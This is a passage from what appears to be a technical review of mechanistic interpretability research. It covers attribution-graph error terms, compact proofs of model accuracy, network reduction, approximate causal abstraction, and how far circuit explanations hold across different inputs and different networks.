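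| 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning from 236 nodes to 137 lowers completeness by four points, while pruning from 55 to 27 lowers it by twelve. In general, the default setting removes about nine in ten nodes and lowers completeness by about 20%. After pruning, the error includes both what the features failed to capture and what the researchers could have shown but left out for readability.

The diagrams most readers see are smaller still. The researchers group similar features, pick the parts they consider most noteworthy, and deliberately don't measure how much of the behaviour the selection accounts for. They often omit parts that are necessary but "boring", such as features that recognise an arithmetic problem as arithmetic.

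Some omissions never show up as error. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, the word "National" has hardly any influence on this answer. The researchers suspect the word acts mainly by directing the model's attention, which their method holds fixed. Even a graph with a completeness of 1 would not explain why the model attended to the words it did.

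An error node also keeps its value when an experimenter changes something else. Suppose a component squares its input, but the features describe it as doubling its input. If the input is 3, the component outputs 9, the features account for 6, and the error node supplies the other 3. If an experimenter raises the input to 4, the component outputs 16, but the corrected model still adds 3 and gives 8 + 3 = 11.

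Ameisen and colleagues tested how well the corrected model predicts the effects of such changes. One layer after an intervention, its predictions pointed in roughly the right direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would be perfect. Errors built up over later layers, and the predicted size of the effects became very inaccurate. For pairs of features, the graph's measure of influence still ranked the effects of ablation fairly well, with a correlation of 0.72. An attribution graph can therefore support a claim about what contributed to one answer and suggest what an intervention would do, but researchers have to check the predicted effect on the original model.

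### Proving that the remainder can do only so much harm

An error term covers one input at a time. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) wanted a guarantee for all the inputs of a task. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layers, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy.

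The explanation is simply that the head attends more to larger numbers, with attention rising about 3.4-fold for each increase of 1, and copies whatever it attends to. The network's other components have little effect. For example, setting the position-dependent part of the attention calculation to zero changed average accuracy from 99.92% to 99.93%.

That ablation is good evidence that position doesn't matter on average, but a proof has to cover every case. Gross and colleagues describe their proofs as a "pessimal ablation", which sets the unexplained parts to whichever possible values do the most damage. If the network would still answer an input correctly, that input counts towards the guaranteed accuracy. Otherwise, it counts as an error, even if the actual network gets it right.

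The most direct proof uses no explanation and runs the network on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs. A shorter proof shows that the network must handle a sequence correctly if it correctly handles certain related sequences, each with at most three different numbers. This reduces the number of cases to the order of 64³, or about 262,000. Even shorter proofs avoid checking every combination of three numbers by making worst-case assumptions about some parts of the network separately.

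| Proof | Estimated operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2<sup>47</sup> (141 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with up to three different numbers | 2<sup>25</sup> (34 million) | 95.31% |
| Avoid checking all combinations of three numbers | 2<sup>21</sup> (2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for shared variables | 2<sup>21</sup> (2 million) | 34.9% |

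The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first and gives up less than five points of guaranteed accuracy. The third reduces the operations by only another factor of 16 but gives up 25 points.

The last row shows that a poor guarantee can come from the proof rather than the explanation. Suppose, for illustration, that two terms depend on the same input. When the input is high, one term is 10 and the other is −10. When it is low, both are 0. Their sum is always zero. But a proof that finds the minimum of each term separately gets 0 and −10, as if the input could be low and high at once, and so guarantees only that the sum is at least −10. Moving everything that depends on the shared input into one term avoids this. In the experiments, this doubled the guarantee without making the proof noticeably longer.

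### Why small errors build up

In a table of the attention scores for every pair of numbers, one pattern dominates, in which the score depends only on the size of the number attended to. This pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one, so ignoring the rest introduces only a small error. But the network produces the table by multiplying several matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combine, their upper bound on the total error was orders of magnitude above the true error, which made the guarantee useless.

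As with the hundred small terms, the real errors don't line up, but a short proof can use that fact only if it includes a short reason why. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks no such reason exists in a form people could understand. If so, even a complete explanation of everything that looks like structure would not give a useful guarantee, because the obstacle is the part without structure.

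They also found some evidence that faithful explanations lead to better guarantees. Among proofs of similar length that keep only the dominant attention pattern, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks where that pattern was more dominant. For the type of proof where this trend was clearest, the pattern's dominance accounted for 41% of the variation in the guarantee.

The guarantee of at least 95.31% accuracy covers every sequence the task allows, so it does not depend on which inputs were sampled. But it does not explain how the network works. Running the network on every input would give a better guarantee without explaining the mechanism at all. The network may also fail on up to 4.69% of inputs, which matters if someone can choose inputs to cause a failure.

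One response is to change the network until the worst case is harmless. If each of the hundred small terms were at most 0.04 in size, their worst possible sum would be −4, the score would never fall below 1, and the guarantee would rise from 0% to 100%. In the podcast interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (AXRP, 2025), Gross described projects to suppress such noise by fine-tuning, or training a finished network a little further. *Evaluating Explanations*, by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, lists as forthcoming a 2025 study by Jaburi, Mehta, Noubir and Gross, *Fine-tuning neural networks to match their interpretation*. A proof obtained this way would apply only to the fine-tuned network, so developers would have to deploy that network to benefit from the guarantee.

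Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider such proofs a "gold standard" for evaluating explanations, but say that nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger networks. The Alignment Research Center, which funded the 2024 work, says in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal, though it values the work as a step towards alternatives. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for typical-case guarantees. For the hundred small terms, that could mean accepting the estimate of three errors in ten million until somebody finds evidence that the signs are linked.

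### Folding the remainder into a smaller network

*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) replaces some of a network's neurons with constants or with weighted sums of the remaining neurons. It then adjusts the weights so that the replaced neurons can be deleted. The smaller network that results also serves as the high-level model.

In the adding network where L3 holds x + y and L1 and L2 each hold half of z, for example, one can delete L2 and add its average value to every output. This makes mean ablation permanent and keeps its small errors. A weighted sum avoids those errors because L2 always equals L1, so one can delete L2, double the weight on L1, and get a smaller network that adds correctly on every input.

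Asiaee tests whether the smaller network is also a causal abstraction by performing interchange interventions on the remaining neurons. Copying L1 from the run on (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 3, 5) makes the original network output 9.5, as before, but the smaller one outputs 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. The smaller network matches the original exactly on ordinary inputs, but it doesn't reproduce how the original responds to interventions.

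Asiaee found a similar difference in a network that recognises handwritten digits. He replaced neurons in a layer of 512 with their averages, then carried out 2,000 interchange interventions, each on a random selection of the remaining neurons. Reducing the number of remaining neurons from 384 to 256 lowered accuracy only from 98.1% to 98.0%, but lowered IIA from 95.2% to 78.2%.

The match was worse on harder tasks. Keeping half the neurons in one layer gave an IIA of 67.5% for a network that sorts photographs into ten categories, and 36.9% for another with a hundred categories. Deleting neurons at random from the first network gave 53.8%, so choosing them carefully helps, but the effect of the deleted neurons still isn't negligible.

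Which neurons seem negligible can depend on the network's parameterisation. Doubling a ReLU neuron's activation and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's behaviour unchanged but quadruples the activation's variance. One existing method deletes the neurons with the lowest variance. When Asiaee rescaled neurons in this way, the sets of neurons the method kept before and after rescaling overlapped about as much as two random sets would. Multiplying each neuron's variance by the squared size of its outgoing weights gives a score that rescaling doesn't change, and this score picked the same neurons every time.

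He also derives a guarantee for IIA:

$$\mathrm{IIA}\ \ge\ 1-M(2\varepsilon)-\frac{D}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $D$ is the average squared difference between the two networks' logits under intervention, summed over all possible answers. $M(2\varepsilon)$ is the share of interventions after which the original network's top answer leads the runner-up by $2\varepsilon$ or less, and $\varepsilon$ can be any positive number. If no logit differs by more than $\varepsilon$, a lead can shrink by at most $2\varepsilon$, so the top answer stays the same whenever its lead is larger than that. The last term is an upper bound on how often any logit differs by more than $\varepsilon$. As a hypothetical example, if $D=0.01$, $\varepsilon=0.5$, and the lead is 1 or less after 3% of interventions, IIA is at least 1 − 0.03 − 0.04 = 93%.

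This guarantee doesn't require the errors to be independent, because $D$ measures their combined effect. But $D$ is an average, so it can be as low as 0.01 even when the squared difference is 10 on one intervention in 1,000. A researcher who estimates $D$ from a few hundred interventions may not sample any with that large a difference.

Retraining makes the deleted neurons even harder to assess. Asiaee deleted up to three-quarters of the neurons in one layer of an image-recognition transformer, then trained the network further. Its accuracy recovered to no more than 0.7 points below the original 84.62%, even when he had chosen the neurons at random. The retrained network can therefore work without those neurons, but the original may still have relied on them.

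Asiaee's method avoids the problem of overly flexible alignment maps because each remaining neuron in the small network corresponds to the same neuron in the original. This also means that the variables of the high-level model are still individual neurons. A researcher who has reduced a layer from 512 neurons to 256 can measure how closely the smaller network matches the original, but still has 256 neurons to explain.

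## On which inputs does a high-level explanation hold?

Anyone explaining a network has to decide which inputs the explanation covers, as well as what to omit and what to state generally. An explanation can be exact on some inputs and wrong on others. For example, the account of the 13-variable network holds for inputs of 0 and 1 but not for all real numbers. A single score for the whole task doesn't show which inputs an explanation fails on.

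### Two inputs that are always equal

Suppose a small network has two inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and three further variables:

$$X_3=X_1,\qquad X_4=X_2,\qquad X_5=X_3.$$

The output is $X_5$. Nothing depends on $X_4$, so only $X_1$ affects the output. Suppose the task contains only two inputs, (0, 0) and (1, 1).

The proposed high-level model is a chain in which $Y_2$ copies $Y_1$ and $Y_3$ copies $Y_2$. The natural alignment matches $Y_1$ with $X_1$, but a researcher could instead match $Y_1$ with $X_2$, $Y_2$ with $X_3$, and $Y_3$ with $X_5$. This second explanation falsely implies that $X_2$ causes the output, yet it passes as a causal abstraction. Without interventions, its predictions are right because the two inputs are always equal. If an experimenter sets $X_3$ to 1 on the input (0, 0), the output becomes 1 in both models, whichever input $Y_1$ stands for. An input such as (1, 0) would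 expose the mistake, since the network outputs 1 and the explanation predicts 0.

One reply is that an explanation's validity on one set of inputs guarantees nothing about other inputs. For any network and an explanation valid on some inputs, one can construct a second network that behaves identically on those inputs but differently on a new one. Every explanation therefore needs further assumptions to rule out such networks. In this case, the researcher could attach the condition "$X_1=X_2$" to the explanation, and all the predictions would be correct.

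The reply is right about prediction, but the condition doesn't correct the account of the mechanism, because even on (0, 0) it is $X_1$ that determines the output. By contrast, an account of the adding network whose L2 stays at zero until x exceeds 1,000 can at least be right about how the network adds small numbers.

An experimenter could refute the false account by changing $X_2$ alone, which would leave the output unchanged. But supplying an input counts as an intervention, so a rule that allows only equal inputs also rules out this experiment. Narrowing the scope of an explanation can thus protect it from refutation, just as dropping a variable can. Testing cases where things that normally occur together do not can remedy this, which is one reason predicting new cases mattered in the reply to the triviality argument.

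### What an average hides

Few high-level models are exact even on the inputs they are meant for. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, define how far a high-level model may depart from the system it describes. Their main example is a model of El Niño that summarises detailed maps of wind and sea temperature in two variables and only approximates the effects of wind.

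The definition keeps the two routes of an exact transformation, but measures the difference between their results instead of requiring them to match:

$$d(\mathcal{L},\mathcal{H})=\max_{u,\,i}\ \mathrm{dist}\Big(\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_{u,i})\big),\ \mathrm{Solve}\big(\mathcal{H}_{u,\omega(i)}\big)\Big).$$

Here $u$ is an input, translated for the high-level model, $i$ is an intervention, and dist is the difference between two high-level states. If the largest difference is at most $\alpha$, the high-level model is an $\alpha$-approximate abstraction. If $\alpha$ is zero, the abstraction is exact. The researcher chooses how to measure the difference, and Beckers and colleagues allow a variable to have zero weight. Errors about that variable then don't count, so the choice of measure can in effect omit it.

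When some inputs are more likely than others, a second version of the definition uses the average error over inputs instead of the error on the worst input, but still uses the worst intervention. A third version, for people who care only about large errors, gives the probability that the error is at least $\beta$.

These versions can rank the same explanations differently. Suppose that one input in 1,000 has x = 1,200 and all the others are small. The network whose L2 adds the excess over 1,000 then departs from the two-stage model by 200 on that input and by nothing on the rest. Compare it with a network that adds 0.2 to every answer:

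| Network | Worst error | Average error | Inputs with an error of 1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong by 200 on one input in 1,000 | 200 | 0.2 | 0.1% |
| Wrong by 0.2 on every input | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0% |

The averages are identical. The networks differ in the other two columns, but no column shows that the inputs that go wrong are those where x exceeds 1,000.

Beckers and colleagues don't think the worst case is always the right standard, because the point of an abstraction is often to exclude rare boundary cases. Someone who sets a room to 70°F doesn't consider superheating one corner and freezing the rest so that the average is 70°F. Another version of their definition therefore weights each way of carrying out an intervention by its probability. People know roughly what those probabilities are for a heater with a fan, but they seldom know which internal states of a neural network are rare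 or which inputs produce them.

Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is also an average, so it doesn't show which inputs an explanation fails on. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ask what an IIA of 70% means, since the explanation could be mostly right or completely misleading. For example, an explanation that works whenever the base and source inputs both belong to a certain 84% of inputs, and fails otherwise, scores 0.84², or about 71%. Another explanation could get the same score with failures scattered over all the inputs, leaving no large set on which it is reliable.

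### A different model for different inputs

In 2020 and 2021, Geiger's group tried to avoid this ambiguity by looking for the largest set of inputs on which an abstraction held perfectly. Pîslar and colleagues consider that standard too rigid because a single failed intervention violates it. They instead combine several high-level models and assign each input to the model that fits it.

They fine-tuned GPT-2 small until it could add three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. The task has 1,000 possible inputs. They then wrote seven candidate causal models, each with one intermediate variable. The variable was one of the three numbers, the sum of two of them, or the total. The model that uses the total is trivial because it describes no step between the input and the answer.

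Alignment searches with rotations showed a gradual change from layer to layer. The researchers could find each number separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. Between those layers, the partial sums had intermediate scores. The sum x + y scored higher than the other two pairs, probably because GPT-2 processes its input from left to right and can use x, but not z, when it processes y. The researchers concluded that a single layer represents different quantities on different inputs.

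Under one possible combined model, the network adds x and y first when x is at most 3, y and z first when x is between 4 and 6, and all three at once when x is larger. On each input, only the variables of the assigned model are active. The strength of the combined model is the share of inputs that it doesn't assign to the trivial model. Assigning every input to the trivial model gives perfect IIA but zero strength, while using one detailed model for every input raises the strength to 1 and usually lowers the IIA.

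To assign inputs to candidate models, the researchers first ran interchange interventions in both directions between every pair of inputs. For each model, they ranked the inputs by how often these interventions succeeded, then added inputs to a set as long as the average accuracy within the set stayed above a threshold. They assigned the largest set to its model and repeated the procedure with the remaining inputs.

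At layer 7 of the adding network, combined models covered more inputs than single ones when the threshold was between 90% and 100%, but they had no advantage at 80%. The second task was to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (X and not Y)", with 64 possible inputs. At layer 10, with perfect accuracy required, no single model covered more than about half of the inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%.

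A combination of models can't cover fewer inputs than its best member, because the procedure starts with that model's set and can only add to it. The evidence that the network really uses different steps on different inputs is therefore the size of this improvement. The accuracy score covers only interventions between inputs in the same set, so it doesn't measure what happens when a value is copied from one set to another.

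The procedure lists inputs without identifying what they have in common. An explanation of the form "the network uses one method on these 32 inputs and another on those 24" is close to the disjunctions that Strevens rejects, such as "a rock or a sonic boom". It becomes more useful if someone can state the condition under which each method applies.

### Looking for the missing variable

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, try to find that condition. Their method has four steps:

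1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, so that the network's mistakes don't look like mistakes in the explanation.
2. Find an alignment whose IIA is above chance but imperfect.
3. Link two inputs if interchange interventions between them succeed in both directions. Then search for a large set, or bucket, in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked.
4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to, and examine what it relies on.

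They tested the method on GPT-2 small, which they had fine-tuned to evaluate "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C each state whether two items in the prompt match or differ. They trained the model only on inputs and answers, and it reached 99.7% accuracy. Their starting hypothesis had a single variable, the final answer. At one position in layer 7, this variable had an IIA of about 78%.

The method divided the inputs by whether A and B were both true. Unless both are true, the answer equals C. This suggests that the network stored C at that position, and that C had been mistaken for the answer because the two match on most inputs.

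A short calculation supports this reading. Each statement is true half the time, so A and B are both true on a quarter of inputs. If the position holds only C, copying it between two inputs in the same bucket always gives the predicted answer, but copying it between buckets gives the wrong answer whenever C is false in the source run, which is half the time. A random pair falls in different buckets with probability 2 × ¼ × ¾ = 3/8, so the expected IIA is 1 − ½ × 3/8 = 13/16, or about 81%, close to the score the researchers found.

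Li and colleagues then added "A and B" as a variable and found a nearly perfect match for it elsewhere in layer 7. They also found a weaker match in layer 5, where repeating the procedure split the inputs according to A. They concluded that the network computes "(A and B) or C" rather than "(A or C) and (B or C)", which gives the same answer for every input.

In this example, leaving out A and B reduces the set of inputs on which the explanation holds. The account "the answer is C" gives the right answer for seven of the eight combinations of true and false, failing only when A and B are true and C is false. When all three are true, its answer is right but its explanation is wrong, because changing C to false would not change the network's answer. The account therefore describes how the network reaches its answer only on the six combinations where A and B are not both true.

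The method can also identify where an explanation holds without producing a better one. Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small language model from Google, read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered a question such as "Who filled a cup?" The hypothesis was that the model finds the relevant statement by its position in the list. Interventions in both directions succeeded for only 24% of pairs. The buckets showed that the hypothesis worked mainly when the relevant statement was one of the first three or the last. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had already found this pattern in 2025 by checking each position separately.

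A simple rule based on those four positions picked out inputs with an IIA of 90%. A classifier using features of the network's activations picked out inputs with an IIA of 98%. Position in the list therefore approximates the boundary well, but the activations contain information about it that the rule leaves out.

A high score within a bucket isn't always informative. In a third experiment, Li and colleagues looked in the activations of Llama 3.1 for a representation of the language spoken in a city. The alignment had an IIA of 14.3% on new examples, yet the method found groups of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities with an IIA of about 98%. If every city in a group has the same language, copying the language from one to another should change nothing, so an alignment with no effect on the output would also score highly. The researchers conclude that the alignment does not represent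 language in general.

They also acknowledge that the method needs a reasonable hypothesis to start from, and that they have tried it mostly on hypotheses with one variable. With several interacting variables, large buckets may be hard to find. Because of the first step, the resulting explanations also don't cover the inputs that the network gets wrong.

### When different circuits share one mechanism

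Researchers can also divide the inputs too finely. As described earlier, the circuit a search finds depends on the sample of prompts and their wording. A researcher who finds one circuit for common words and another for rare words might therefore conclude that the network needs two explanations when one would be enough.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu et al., 2026) tested this conclusion on a copying task. Each prompt contained five random words, a sixth word to remember, ten distracting words, and the first five words again. The model then had to produce the sixth. All the words in a prompt came from one of four bands of frequency in the training data, or from a mixture of the bands. The researchers ran the ACDC search on five Pythia models, with three samples for each of these five conditions, and obtained 75 circuits.

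The circuits depended on the band. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, two circuits from the same band had an average overlap of 0.385, compared with 0.366 for circuits from different bands. The difference was small but statistically reliable in all five models. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were also slightly bigger than circuits for common ones.

The researchers then tested whether the connections found in only one band had an effect specific to that band. They started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those found in only one. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the band the added connections came from and by 73.3 points on the others. Across the five models, the benefit to other bands was between 81% and 97% of the benefit to the original band. Interchange interventions gave similar results.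 In the four larger models, copying the internal state from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another produced the source prompt's word at least 94% of the time, about as often as copying within a band.

A test that finds no difference is convincing only if it would have detected one, so the researchers trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or use a memorised table, depending on the prompt's first word. In six of these networks, ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by 0.211, compared with 0.789 for repeated searches on the same rule, and the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

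This is good evidence that a single explanation covers common and rare words in the copying task, at least at the level of connections between components. The study didn't test for differences between positions in the text or between features inside a component. An individual circuit may still cover fewer words than the mechanism does. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common words, while circuits found on more common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. The intact model was at least 92.9% accurate on every frequency band. A single search on common words could therefore produce a circuit that omits connections needed for many rare words.

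Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. The asymmetry mostly reversed when they repeated the study on subject–verb agreement, where rarer words didn't consistently produce larger circuits. Combining searches helps with the underlying problem. In the four larger copying models, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the connections common to all five and the full circuits.

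Some differences between prompts do seem to reflect different mechanisms. The paper cites Franco and colleagues (2026), who found that circuits for the two-name task fell into families according to the sentence template. It also cites Mahaut and Franzon (2025), who found that models can produce similar-looking repetition through different internal computations. In 2024, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso showed that the well-known circuit for the two-name task fails systematically on certain kinds of input. To find out whether two circuits need separate explanations, a researcher has to test each on the other's inputs, because comparing their diagrams isn't enough.

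### From one network to another

Scope can also mean the set of networks an explanation holds for. If two networks share an explanation, researchers can study the smaller one and apply what they learn to the larger. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to detect whether two networks share an explanation without first explaining either one. They count two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other.

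Their test makes variants of each network by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave the explanation intact. It then compares a network's activations with those of its own variant and those of the other network to see which are more similar. Similarity here means how well a linear function can convert one set of activations into the other. If the two networks share an explanation, the variant and the other network should each be the closer match about half the time, and the score is close to 1. If the variant is always the closer match, the score is 0.

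Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for the task, four that sort the list and two that count, and generated 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm had high scores. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, but pairs that combined a sorting and a counting algorithm averaged only 0.01. Whether two networks that sort differently share an explanation therefore depends on how general the explanation is. "It sorts the list and checks the result" is true of both, but a precise account of the steps would distinguish them.

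They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models of various sizes on the names task. Earlier studies had found one circuit for this task across the GPT-2 models and a different one across the Pythia models. The average scores within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92, and the average between families was 0.13. Two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to a GPT-2 model, which they can't fully explain. The test also depends on the circuits being correct. If a circuit wrongly omits a component, changing that component may produce a network that no longer fits the original explanation.

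Sun and Toneva use interpretive compression to measure how much an explanation leaves unspecified. It is the greatest distance between any two networks that fit the explanation. This distance is zero when the explanation is the complete network and only one alignment is allowed, because no other network fits. If the explanation is a single box between input and output and any alignment is allowed, every network that computes the same function fits.

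Omitting variables lets an explanation fit more networks when the remaining functions still account for the omitted variables' effects. The formula "(A and B) or C", with no intermediate variables, is right for all eight combinations of truth values and fits any network that solves the task, including one that computes "(A or C) and (B or C)". Adding "A and B" as an intermediate variable would exclude that network. The explanation "the answer is C" omits more, but it does not account for the influence of A and B. It is therefore reliable only on inputs where A and B are not both true, and it would also fit a network whose output did not depend on A or B. If A were false in every test prompt, the formula and the shorter explanation would make the same predictions, so the tests could not show whether omitting A and B was safe.
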